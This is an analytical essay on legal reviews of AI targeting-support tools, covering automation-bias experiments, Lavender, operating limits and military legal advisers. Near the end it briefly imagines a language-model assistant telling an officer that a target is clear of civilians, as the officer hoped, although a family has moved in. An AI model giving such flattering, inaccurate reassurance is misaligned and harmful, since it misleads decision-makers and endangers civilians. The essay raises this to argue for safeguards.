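A combined review assumes that someone can predict, at least roughly, how analysts will treat the program's output, because engineers can't hold the analysts' behavior fixed during the review as they can the program. If the shares of wrong and right names that analysts reject vary unpredictably with the crew, the screen and the time of night, reviewers can learn little from a trial before deployment.

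Users may trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that too much trust, known as automation bias, can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. These include errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because the system raised no alarm. For example, a planner who sees no residents on the screen may fail to ask who lives above a workshop.

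Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. When a tool nominates targets, aversion mostly means that the force misses some valid ones, but rejecting a tool's warning that a building is a school can be as deadly as blind trust.

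### Two experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used a few features of an aircraft's shape to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They practised five times with feedback and then did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look and parts of the aircraft hidden.

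After giving a first answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. They were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, a little knowledge of AI seems to have produced the most reliance on it. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, those with a little more did so 25% of the time, and those with the most did so 16% of the time.

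These rates count every changed answer, including changes that corrected a mistake. Participants also got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how often a competent analyst would be misled.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

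| | Cadets | Matched public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for background (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also conclude from the last row that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but that row may include trials it was meant to exclude. They describe the count as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, and it contains 516 cadet trials. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, would produce only about 524 trials with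 AI advice, so the count seems to include most of the trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer.

If those trials are still in the count, many cadets counted as rejecting right advice had already answered correctly. The finding on automation bias would still hold, and the rates would even be too low for both groups, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone whose first answer was already wrong.

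The result may not fully carry over to trained targeting staff. The researchers could not assign West Point training at random, and the cadets were better at the task and more often male than the other participants. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences, but it is based on only 20 errors by cadets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

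The survey task also differs from an analyst's work. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI may not apply to another, and the same is true of reassuring results. Participants could see a wing shape on the screen, but an analyst can't see whether someone belongs to an armed group. Participants also committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, while an analyst usually sees the machine's nomination first. About half of the advice was wrong and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas an analyst may have spent three months approving good nominations.

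### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The study closest to real targeting work is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The researchers built a replica of a decision support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially where the expected collateral damage was high.

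One of the researchers described what appears to be the same study for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The researcher also complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence, a fair criticism of much of the legal literature, which tends to cite studies from aviation and medicine.

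The result seriously undermines the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the screen shows. But people who are generally reluctant to approve are not necessarily good at finding mistakes. Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and distrustful checkers reject 30% of the names regardless of whether they are right. They approve 630 right names and 70 wrong ones. Fewer wrong names go forward, but the share that is wrong is still 10%.

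Explaining the system's output reduced the aversion in the Israeli experiments. Whether that is an improvement depends on which extra strikes people approved. A reviewer would want separate approval rates for right and wrong recommendations, since an explanation that makes both more convincing could do harm.

Australian researchers have also watched people make choices in simulations instead of only asking them questions. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes 2024 experiments on software that detects and labels items on a screen, in which participants decided whether to shoot. The researchers note that there is little evidence for the common assumption that such labels reduce errors. In another article from the Centre, they suggest that users may sometimes give the tool's data no weight. A follow-up study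 used a more controlled choice experiment because the pilot had not adequately separated the AI's effect from other influences.

The experiments do not support a single prediction. Members of the public followed wrong advice fairly often, cadets did so less often, and Israeli personnel leaned towards distrust. A reviewer who applied a standard rate of automation bias from the literature to a new tool would probably be wrong, and might expect over-reliance from users who distrust the tool. This strengthens the case for testing the actual tool with users like those who will operate it.

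### Pace, screens and long runs of good advice

Such trials also have to reproduce the working conditions. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The effect is small, but so was the change in conditions, and the harder rounds combined less time with a more obscured aircraft. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when an army cuts the time for a check from an hour to a minute. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites older research in which people deferred to machines more under pressure and stress.

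Screen design also affects how users treat the advice, though more explanation is not always better. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. A system could apply this by showing the analyst a person's file and asking for a judgement before revealing the machine's score, the same order as in the aircraft experiments. This would take longer, and some analysts would presumably learn to enter a quick guess and wait for the score.

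Repeated approval may be the most important condition and is the hardest to reproduce. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This gives some support to the earlier example in which a better program made its checkers careless.

An analyst who spends 12 minutes on each name checks 50 names in a ten-hour day. If 10% of the names are wrong, the analyst sees five wrong ones a day. If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, the analyst sees one every two days and has to stay alert through about 99 correct names to catch it. An hour-long trial would not show how well analysts catch such rare errors in their third month.

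### Lavender and the Patriot missiles

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each name from Israel's Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They did so even though the army reportedly knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.

The Israel Defense Forces denied this account in a statement to The Guardian, saying that they do not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that their information systems are only tools for analysts, and that their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because the officers were describing what people did rather than what the rules require. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect.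 Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is difficult to establish what role such a system played in a particular use of force without privileged access. The officers' accounts are a good reason to ask how long a check takes, but they are poor evidence of the average time because nobody outside the military can tell how typical those officers were or how many other people examined the same names.

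Israeli personnel distrusted a targeting system in an experiment, while others reportedly approved names in seconds. Both can be true, because the experiment measured what individuals prefer to do and the press accounts describe work under orders. An officer who personally distrusts the machine may still spend only 20 seconds on a name if the unit expects it. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that procedures could require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The excess trust would then result from a decision by senior officers, which an experiment on individual psychology would miss.

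Human and institutional habits also combined in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence missiles hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of failures involving the automated tracking, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

One of the aircraft was a British Tornado. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The two accidents show that an army can teach its people to over-trust a machine. They can't be used to measure current AI, because they involved older software and crews with very little time, and two accidents are too few to calculate an error rate.

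### What training can change

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. No public experiment seems to have randomly assigned targeting staff to a course on automation bias and then compared how many wrong target nominations the trained and untrained staff caught. Military education and teaching about AI may have improved the cadets' results, but other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

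Horowitz and Kahn's findings suggest that a short course could even worsen over-reliance on AI. People with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, and only those with a lot relied on it less. The study measured existing knowledge and included no training, so its results may not show how one person's reliance changes during a course. Still, they are a good reason to test users after training instead of counting the hours they attended.

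Anyone who signs approvals should also worry about how the cadets responded to claims of testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the cadets were responding to the label. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it might be in service but was not in this experiment. A "legally reviewed" certificate could have the same effect as the testing label, which was one of the arguments against extending reviews to decision support.

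Reviewers can reduce this risk by telling users where the tool fails, not only that it passed. For example, an analyst who is told that the tool misses courtyard houses in poor light can look for them.

### Requirements that a reviewer could set

The most detailed source of ideas is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that the University of Southern Denmark published in collaboration with SIPRI. The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. It lists practices that support human agency at nine stages of a system's life, from planning to retirement.

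The toolkit is based on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 participants, not on experiments. The participants who agreed to be named include Assaad, Dorsey, Goussac, Klonowska and Lewis, so its agreement with their proposals does not independently confirm them. The toolkit states that its practices are not equivalent to states' legal obligations, including those under Article 36. A reviewer could make some of these practices conditions of approval, but should not present them as treaty requirements.

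The toolkit calls for users to learn about blind spots, unusual cases and failures, and how to respond when a failure occurs. For a nomination tool, this might mean working through real examples of old building labels, shared phones and civilians who match the proxies. Users would also need to know which checks can expose each error, because rereading the tool's summary will not reveal that a photograph is ten years old.

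Practice with planted errors fits the toolkit's call for continuous training in cross-checking, and it gives analysts experience of rejecting a convincing nomination. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl warns that people are likely to miss a misclassification that matches their own assumptions, such as when software treats a disabled civilian's unusual way of walking as a threat. Errors of this kind would be useful to plant, since absurd ones would be easy to catch and would teach very little.

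A reviewer could also require each user to be certified by passing such an exercise before checking live nominations. Ten planted errors are enough to tell the careful checkers of the earlier example from the hurried ones, but not to identify a mediocre checker. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run will pass about 38% of the time. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 35, the same person will pass about 10% of the time.

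Certificates should expire, because skills fade and tools change. The toolkit recommends continuous training and new training after updates, and warns that routine use of AI can weaken human skills. A refresher could therefore include a day of work without the tool. It should come soon after any update that changes the kinds of mistakes the tool makes, since users may still be looking for the old ones.

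These measures help only if people have time to apply them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that an American army corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Much of the work it removed was probably clerical, but a hundredfold cut in staff also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. A reviewer could require a minimum number of certified checkers per shift and a minimum time per decision, both based on the trial in which the checkers performed well enough.

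A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but an analyst can spend 12 minutes looking at a screen without questioning what it shows. Greipl thinks that time limits and similar safeguards may reduce uncritical trust but are unlikely to be sufficient. The toolkit also suggests having several people review a targeting decision. This works best if the second person does not see the first one's answer. Two checkers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but close to 20% if the second usually agreed with the first.

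### When war departs from the tested procedure

The most important objection is that all this evidence comes from people who know that nobody will die. In a war, analysts may be exhausted, afraid or angry, and some will have lost friends. Commanders may demand more targets, and the rule requiring two checkers may be dropped when there are too few staff. On this view, users who catch 80% of errors during a review will not keep doing so in a war.

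Much of this is true, and better experiments would not fully answer it. No ethical trial can reproduce the stress of war, and the Lavender accounts, if they are accurate, describe checks that no ministry would have written into its manual. Policy changes are especially hard to foresee because a commander can lower the required confidence level within hours.

A legal review covers expected use, not every possible misuse, but expected use means what the force can realistically expect, even if its manual describes something else. If a ministry plans for 1,000 nominations a day and only a handful of checkers, a reviewer can calculate that checks will be hurried, and hurried checking is therefore part of the expected use. If reports from the first month of a war show that checks take 20 seconds, then 20-second checks are part of normal use from then on, regardless of the directive.

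A reviewer can also make monitoring a condition of approval. The toolkit recommends logging the targeting process and collecting data during use, much as flight recorders do. In a June 2026 statement to the UN's informal exchanges on military AI, Bode (2026) called for channels for sharing knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command, and for feedback between a system's use and the earlier stages of its life cycle. These channels would let an analyst who thinks the pace has become dangerous tell someone who can change it.

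Some of the most useful signs can be observed without knowing which nominations were wrong. In the earlier example, the careful checkers rejected 125 of 1,000 names and the hurried ones rejected 38. A fall from 125 to 38 would show up in the logs within days. It would not prove that the checkers had become careless, because they would also reject fewer names if the tool improved. If the tool's wrong nominations fell from 100 to 50, careful checkers would reject about 88 names.

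Planted errors can distinguish between the two explanations. Airport security services already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A force could do the same with fictional people in its list of nominations, as long as the software removes every one of them before the list reaches the planners. If checkers caught 80% of the planted names in the trial and now catch 30%, the approval relies on a level of checking that no longer exists. A reviewer can require this monitoring but can't guarantee that a force will be willing to collect unwelcome figures during a war and act on them.

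A cautious reviewer would not rely on a single prediction of how users will behave. Testers could measure the tool with careful users and again with tired users working at the worst plausible pace. If the second result is still acceptable, the approval does not depend much on predicting behaviour. If only the first is acceptable, the tool's lawful use depends on conditions that war tends to erode, and the reviewer can refuse approval until the software is better or the safeguards are harder to abandon.

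## Operating limits and the legal advisers who apply them

A force can easily abandon safeguards that its analysts have never heard of. Reviewers may finish their work years before a war, in a ministry far from the headquarters where analysts will use the tool. Governments usually keep reviews secret, so the analysts and even their commander may never read them. Somebody therefore has to turn the reviewers' findings into limits that people can follow during operations.

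Buchan describes the legal review as a "dyadic process" between the reviewer and the commander. The commander, who knows the battlefield, has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful. The reviewer has the test results but cannot foresee that attack, so the reviewer looks for circumstances in which the technology makes the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions harder to follow, and passes these on as conditions or guidance.

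Buchan's example is an armed vehicle that distinguishes civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but poorly at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. A commander with the reviewer's checklist can read the forecast, look at the ground and order a low speed. However, the imagined test results cover only two of the eight combinations of speed, ground and weather. A commander who has to send the vehicle slowly over stable ground in the rain would need more results than Buchan describes.

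Some of Buchan's other conditions leave the commander less choice. Buchan would have the reviewer of an autonomous incendiary weapon allow its use only against structures or vehicles with nobody present. For Where's Daddy?, the Israeli system that reports when a target is at home, the reviewer should warn commanders that the expected civilian harm may be excessive. Commanders would have to assess that harm carefully before each attack and consider waiting until fewer civilians are present, or using a more precise or less destructive munition.

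The conditions for Where's Daddy? add little to the law of attack, which already requires most of them. They are still useful as a warning to an officer who might otherwise see only an alert that the target has come home. A reviewer could go further and require a count of the people in the building after the alert.

This division of work also partly answers McClelland's objection that nobody can anticipate rules of engagement in a legal review, because the reviewer only has to supply limits for whoever writes the rules for a future operation. In the presentation *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) asks whether an AI system that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is still unlawful if a force uses it in a desert. It may be lawful if the desert is empty, but "use only where there are no civilians" is a poor condition unless someone can check whether any are there.

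### Five sample conditions for a nomination tool

A checklist for decision support is harder to write than one for the vehicle, because a commander cannot see a stale label or a misleading proxy by looking outside. The reviewer has to find limits that people can check or the software can measure. The five conditions below are examples with invented numbers. A real reviewer would take the numbers from tests of the tool and its users.

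| Limit | Sample condition | Test result that might justify it | Place in military orders | Software setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted area | Use nominations only in the four districts that the tests covered | More wrong flags on the kinds of building found elsewhere | Rules of engagement, as a zone | No nominations outside a boundary on the map |
| Type of target | Nominate military vehicles and installations, but not people or homes | Good results for vehicles and installations, poor ones for people | Rules of engagement or a targeting directive | Other categories switched off |
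| Age of data | Do not pass on a building unless someone has observed it in the past 30 days | More errors as images get older | Targeting directive | A lock on any building without a recent observation |
| Minimum independent evidence | Support each nomination with at least one source that the tool did not use | Checkers who reread the tool's own data catch few errors | Targeting directive | A required entry for the source, which cannot be one of the tool's inputs |
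| Maximum recommendations per checker per hour | Five | Checkers catch 80% of wrong nominations at this pace, but only 20% at a faster one | Tactical directive or standard operating procedure | No sixth nomination until the hour is over |

A single limit on the age of data is probably too crude, so a reviewer might set a separate limit for each kind of object and data. A month-old photograph of a bridge may be good enough, while an hour-old phone location may be useless.

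The evidence condition has the clearest legal basis. Wolf places the measures that reduce the risk of attacking the wrong target under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to verify that targets are military objectives. The article doesn't specify a number of sources, so "at least one" is a practical choice.

Some critics would not accept any of these conditions as sufficient for now. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for the advocacy group Article 36, call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life and death decisions. Requiring one independent source moves in that direction but would not fully satisfy them. If an analyst adds one blurred photograph to a high-confidence nomination,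 the software's output may still be the main reason for the attack.

If each checker is limited to five nominations an hour and works a ten-hour shift, a tool that produces 1,000 nominations a day needs 20 checkers. If only 15 turn up each day, 250 nominations will be unchecked after the first day and 1,000 after the fourth. Commanders would then be under pressure to raise the hourly limit. It would be safer to delete unchecked nominations after a day than to let them accumulate, especially as their data would be getting older.

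Limits can also interact. Kwik is developing a toolkit on the factors that affect legal compliance, in which some factors form "dangerous combinations" and others involve trade-offs. For example, a checker at the end of a shift might receive a nomination for a building at the edge of the permitted area, with a 29-day-old photograph. The nomination meets every condition, but it may be much riskier than one close to a single limit. Testers would have to try such combinations to find out.

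Urgent cases are harder, because the force may not have 12 minutes to check a nomination if a rocket launcher is about to fire. A condition with no exception would probably not last beyond the first such case, but an exception for anything urgent could soon cover most nominations. One solution is to let soldiers use the nomination to decide where to look, but not as evidence. They could then attack the launcher under the ordinary rules, based on what they can see for themselves.

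### Putting the limits into orders and software

Rules of engagement are the most obvious place for such limits. They set out when military forces may use force and with what restrictions, and combine legal, political and military requirements. Tobias Vestner, in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that they suit AI because planners can write them for a specific mission and change them as events develop. They could specify where and for which tasks operators may use an AI system, the form of human control, and time checks. They could also specify when a commander must seek legal advice, or when new features in an algorithm require another legal review.

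Alongside rules of engagement, targeting directives restrict what a force may attack and explain how to minimise civilian harm, and tactical directives regulate a type of mission or the use of a particular weapon system. The first two sample conditions fit rules of engagement well because both limit what the force may do. The limit on checkers fits less well, because rules of engagement don't usually cover how staff operate their equipment.

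In November 2024, Kwik led a workshop at the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, where legal, military and technical experts tried to write instructions for a fictional AI system. *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (Asser Institute, 2025) reports that the experts agreed that traditional numbered rules of engagement remain fundamental, but that AI's complexity and unpredictability may require flexible directives written for the system and its context. The institute's summary, *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), adds that control requires risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators.

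The workshop discussed military AI in general and did not write the five sample conditions, but its conclusion seems right for a nomination tool. A short numbered rule can authorise the tool in a named district. It would be a poor place to explain that the approval covers one version of the model, that the tests used dry-season images, and that the evidence must come from a source the tool did not use. A separate directive can include these details, and staff can rewrite it when engineers update the model.

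Flexibility also makes limits easier to remove. According to Vestner, rules of engagement usually specify who may change a limit at each level of command. That works for a limit based on military caution, but a commander who relaxes a limit from a legal review may go beyond the uses that the reviewer found lawful. The directive should therefore mark which limits came from the review. Commanders could tighten these limits, for example from five nominations an hour to three, but would need fresh legal advice to loosen them.

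Orders may also fail to reach the analysts. Forces generally don't give rules of engagement to all ranks, and soldiers often receive a simplified version on a card. A card about when to open fire is unlikely to mention old building labels. Software settings avoid this problem because an analyst cannot pass on a locked nomination, even if nobody has explained the rule.

A ministry is more likely to get these settings if it asks for them before buying the tool. The contract could require an adjustable age limit and a record of everyone who changed it, in line with Goussac and Boulanin's procurement study for SIPRI (2026).

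Software settings can check that an analyst has entered a second source, but not that the source is independent. Engineers or administrators may also be able to change a setting quietly, whereas changing an order normally requires someone with the authority to sign it. A force would do best to use both settings and orders, and to send any change in the settings to the legal adviser.

### Article 82 and the lawyer in the targeting cycle

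Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states, in peacetime and in war, to have legal advisers available when necessary to commanders at the appropriate level. They advise on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the armed forces about them. The article does not specify how many advisers a state needs or require them to have technical training. It also gives them no veto, so the commander still makes the decision.

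Legal advisers can contribute throughout the targeting cycle. According to Vestner, they usually write and manage the rules of engagement. When staff develop targets, advisers can check whether a person or building meets the legal definition of a target. When planners choose a weapon, advisers can ask about expected civilian harm and available precautions. During an attack, they may have to answer urgent questions over a radio.

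American military lawyers, known as judge advocates or JAGs, have become deeply involved in targeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes the researcher Craig Jones, who wrote in 2021 that one adviser reported giving legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan. The United States reports a pace of about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that pace, decision support could generate as much work in little more than a day if advisers had to see every target.

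### Can the adviser replace the review?

The strongest support for using a legal adviser in place of a formal review comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations. Buchan reports that most of its experts concluded that advice from a lawyer at the relevant level of command could "suffice in lieu of a formal legal review". They were discussing the general duty of all states to ensure that their cyber means of warfare are lawful. The manual covers the more specific duty of parties to Additional Protocol I separately, so the majority's view is weak authority for skipping an Article 36 review.

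The idea, like Germany's practice with cyber weapons, makes some sense for a tool that programmers build for one operation. Buchan also notes that Article 36 doesn't require a standing committee, and that even a battlefield commander could conduct a review, probably with a legal adviser.

But Buchan doubts this would work for complicated AI. The commander and adviser may not understand the technology, and may have no practical way to consult the people who do. They may also lack the necessary legal knowledge, because the review covers every rule of international law that binds the state. Buchan's example is AI surveillance of a crowded city, which may raise difficult privacy questions, including whether it passes a strict eight-part test from the European Court of Human Rights. Buchan thinks a diverse team of experts working away from the battlefield may sometimes be the only way to get an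 accurate answer.

These doubts apply strongly to a nomination tool, because an adviser cannot judge its error rate from single nominations. The Tallinn approach is more useful for a small change to a tool that a full team has already reviewed. For example, an adviser could probably approve a shorter age limit for images without waiting for the ministry.

### Applying the conditions during an operation

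A more modest role for the adviser is to apply the conditions the reviewer has set. Several participants in a 2023 expert meeting, which Buchan cites, wanted the users of autonomous weapons and their legal advisers to understand the conditions under which a reviewer had assessed the weapon, including the expected threat and command arrangements and any restrictions. The participants thought this would help people tell when a weapon needs another review and when it needs only operational legal advice.

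The same distinction applies to decision support. If the tool nominates a fuel depot inside the permitted area but the latest photograph is 40 days old, the adviser can recommend a new photograph, and the original approval still applies. If the commander wants to use the tool to nominate people, more evidence about one person does not solve the problem, because the approval excludes that use. The adviser should send the question back to the reviewer.

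To apply operating limits, the adviser needs to know both the limits and the reasons for them. Someone who knows only that images must be no more than 30 days old can't judge whether it matters that one is 31 days old. If the reviewer explained that errors rose sharply after the harvest, when farmers moved their vehicles into barns, the adviser would know to worry about a ten-day-old image from harvest time. Written reasons are especially useful because the reviewer may have moved to another job. A ministry could give advisers a short extract from the review with the limits and reasons, while keeping the most sensitive test results secret.

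An Australian article on The Cove imagines how little time may be available. At 2.47 a.m., a commander receives a target recommendation from a coalition partner's AI model. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer:

1. Can we identify the target as lawful on evidence independent of the AI?
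2. Is the attack proportionate, given the estimated civilian harm?
3. Where did the data come from, and are there any warnings about them?
4. Do Australia's own rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner applies?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

That leaves six seconds for each question, so the script can work only if staff have already prepared most of the answers. The last question is a clever way to find what everyone has overlooked. A lawyer who has a good answer to it should probably ask for the ten seconds.

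The Cove's other proposals include a second authority for riskier strikes, and a warning flag for recommendations that come from a partner, data of unknown origin or a recently updated model. The flag changes the records that staff must keep and can lead to a later review, but it doesn't stop a strike. This makes it weaker than the sample condition on old data, which stops the nomination until someone has looked at the building again.

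The scenario also shows that software settings cannot always enforce a reviewer's limits. The partner owns the tool, so the Australian commander may be unable to change its settings. If the partner accepts images up to 90 days old and Australia's reviewer accepts only those up to 30 days old, the tool will not flag a 60-day-old image. The Australian adviser may be the only person able to notice that the image is too old under Australia's limit.

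### Reviewing the adviser's access, training and workload

If the force relies on a lawyer to notice such things, a reviewer might ask whether the lawyer realistically can. The reviewer would then treat the lawyer as part of the human–machine system and examine the lawyer's training, workload and access to information as well as the analysts'. Nobody seems to have proposed this outright, but it follows from the logic of the combined review, and SIPRI's attention to who can authorise the use of a system lends it some support.

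The Cove comes closest, because it gives the legal officer a written procedure and a place in the sequence of decisions. But it doesn't call for a weapons reviewer to examine whether the officer can follow that procedure. The participants in the 2023 meeting wanted advisers to understand the conditions, which supports reviewing their training but doesn't address their workload. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja observe that opaque AI complicates the work of both reviewers and the advisers who support operations in real time, but they don't propose a review of the advisers.

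The reviewer could include lawyers in the trial with planted errors and see which problems they notice. The reviewer would also check whether advisers can open the original image, call a technical expert and ask for a delay. If advisers spend five minutes on each of 1,000 nominations, the work takes about 83 hours and requires nine lawyers on ten-hour shifts. At 30 seconds each, one lawyer could finish in a little over eight hours. A plan that provides one lawyer for 1,000 nominations therefore leaves time only for very short checks, even if it is labelled "full legal oversight".

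There are good objections to assessing legal advisers as part of the review. A lawyer is not a weapon, so Article 36 would cover the adviser's role only as part of a method of warfare, and some lawyers would call that role a battlefield tactic and exclude it from the review. Measuring advisers might also threaten their independence. If a ministry counted how often each lawyer objected, ambitious lawyers might learn to object less. The reviewer could reduce this risk by assessing advisers' working conditions and the results of trials, rather than the advice individuals give in real operations.

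### What advisers know and what the screen shows them

The complaint that advisers lack technical knowledge is fair but easy to exaggerate. An adviser needs to know only what the tool may be used for, which mistakes it tends to make and whom to call about a strange result, not how engineers train a neural network. Advisers still need time for training, and someone must be available to take their calls.

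The problem is harder when the adviser sees only the software's summary. The ICRC blog article *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that AI systems change the factual basis of legal judgement by shaping what decision-makers can anticipate, compare and justify before an attack. For example, the screen may show "low civilian presence" because the software has detected few phones. If the people nearby don't own phones, an adviser can apply the proportionality rule correctly and still give bad advice.

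Access to the underlying data would help the adviser only if there is time to use it. In April 2026, the Centre for International Law in Singapore held a workshop for a planned West Point manual on the law of AI in warfare. Its *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) warns that the shrinking time between observation and action challenges legal frameworks built on deliberation. For a nomination tool, the reviewer could require the screen to show how the software estimated civilian presence and when it last received data. That information would take up a line or two and save the adviser from searching for it.

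Advisers may also start using AI themselves, for instance to summarise a target file or draft legal advice. There seems to be no public study of how often military lawyers do this or how it affects their advice. The closest evidence is a general warning about language models that tell users what they want to hear. In an interview with Stories of Purpose, Kwik imagines an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians, as the officer hoped, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

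A lawyer could receive the same false reassurance. If the legal assistant and the nomination tool draw on the same database, the lawyer's check could also repeat the tool's mistake while looking like a second opinion. A reviewer could extend the condition on independent evidence to the lawyer's tools.

### Whether there are enough lawyers

Recent evidence on the supply of advisers is mostly American and indirect. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Eight months later, Defense One's *Hegseth fired the Air Force's top lawyer* (2025) reported that the Air Force's acting replacement had stepped down and that nobody had yet been nominated to fill either of the service's two top legal posts permanently.

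In March 2026, Hegseth ordered a review of all military legal offices. In a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026), he said that bloated and duplicative legal offices had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in operations "where seconds and minutes count". The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* similarly attributes a shortage of judge advocates partly to judge advocates doing work that civilian lawyers could do. If the services moved lawyers from routine paperwork to operations, targeting teams could gain advisers.

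Critics, however, expect the review to weaken the legal offices. In Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026), Sean Timmons said the intention was to cut legal staff considerably. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) reports that some current and former military lawyers fear Hegseth will gut legal oversight. The services had 45 days to assess their offices and another six months to make changes, so they should have finished by about the end of October 2026, but the results do not seem to be public.

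The Pentagon has also announced plans to lend judge advocates to civilian work. According to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026), they would serve as temporary immigration judges and fill vacancies in federal prosecutors' offices. These assignments seem to be in tension with the aim of returning lawyers to operations. *Pentagon's use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (June 2026), from Elizabeth Warren's office, describes a provision in a Senate committee's defence bill that would order Congress's watchdog to study how the assignments affect morale and readiness.

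These sources show pressure on the profession, but none gives the number of lawyers who advise on targeting, so they don't measure a shortage in any headquarters. Staffing is also only part of the problem. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from serving as a safeguard against misuse of the military. An adviser who has seen senior lawyers lose their jobs may hesitate to object, even with enough time to read the file.

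A reviewer can't control how a government treats its lawyers, but can avoid assuming, when approving a tool, that enough of them will be available. The approval could limit the number of nominations based on how many advisers are on duty. If each nomination needs five minutes of legal advice and only one adviser is working a ten-hour shift, the force could send at most 120 nominations forward, however many the software produces.
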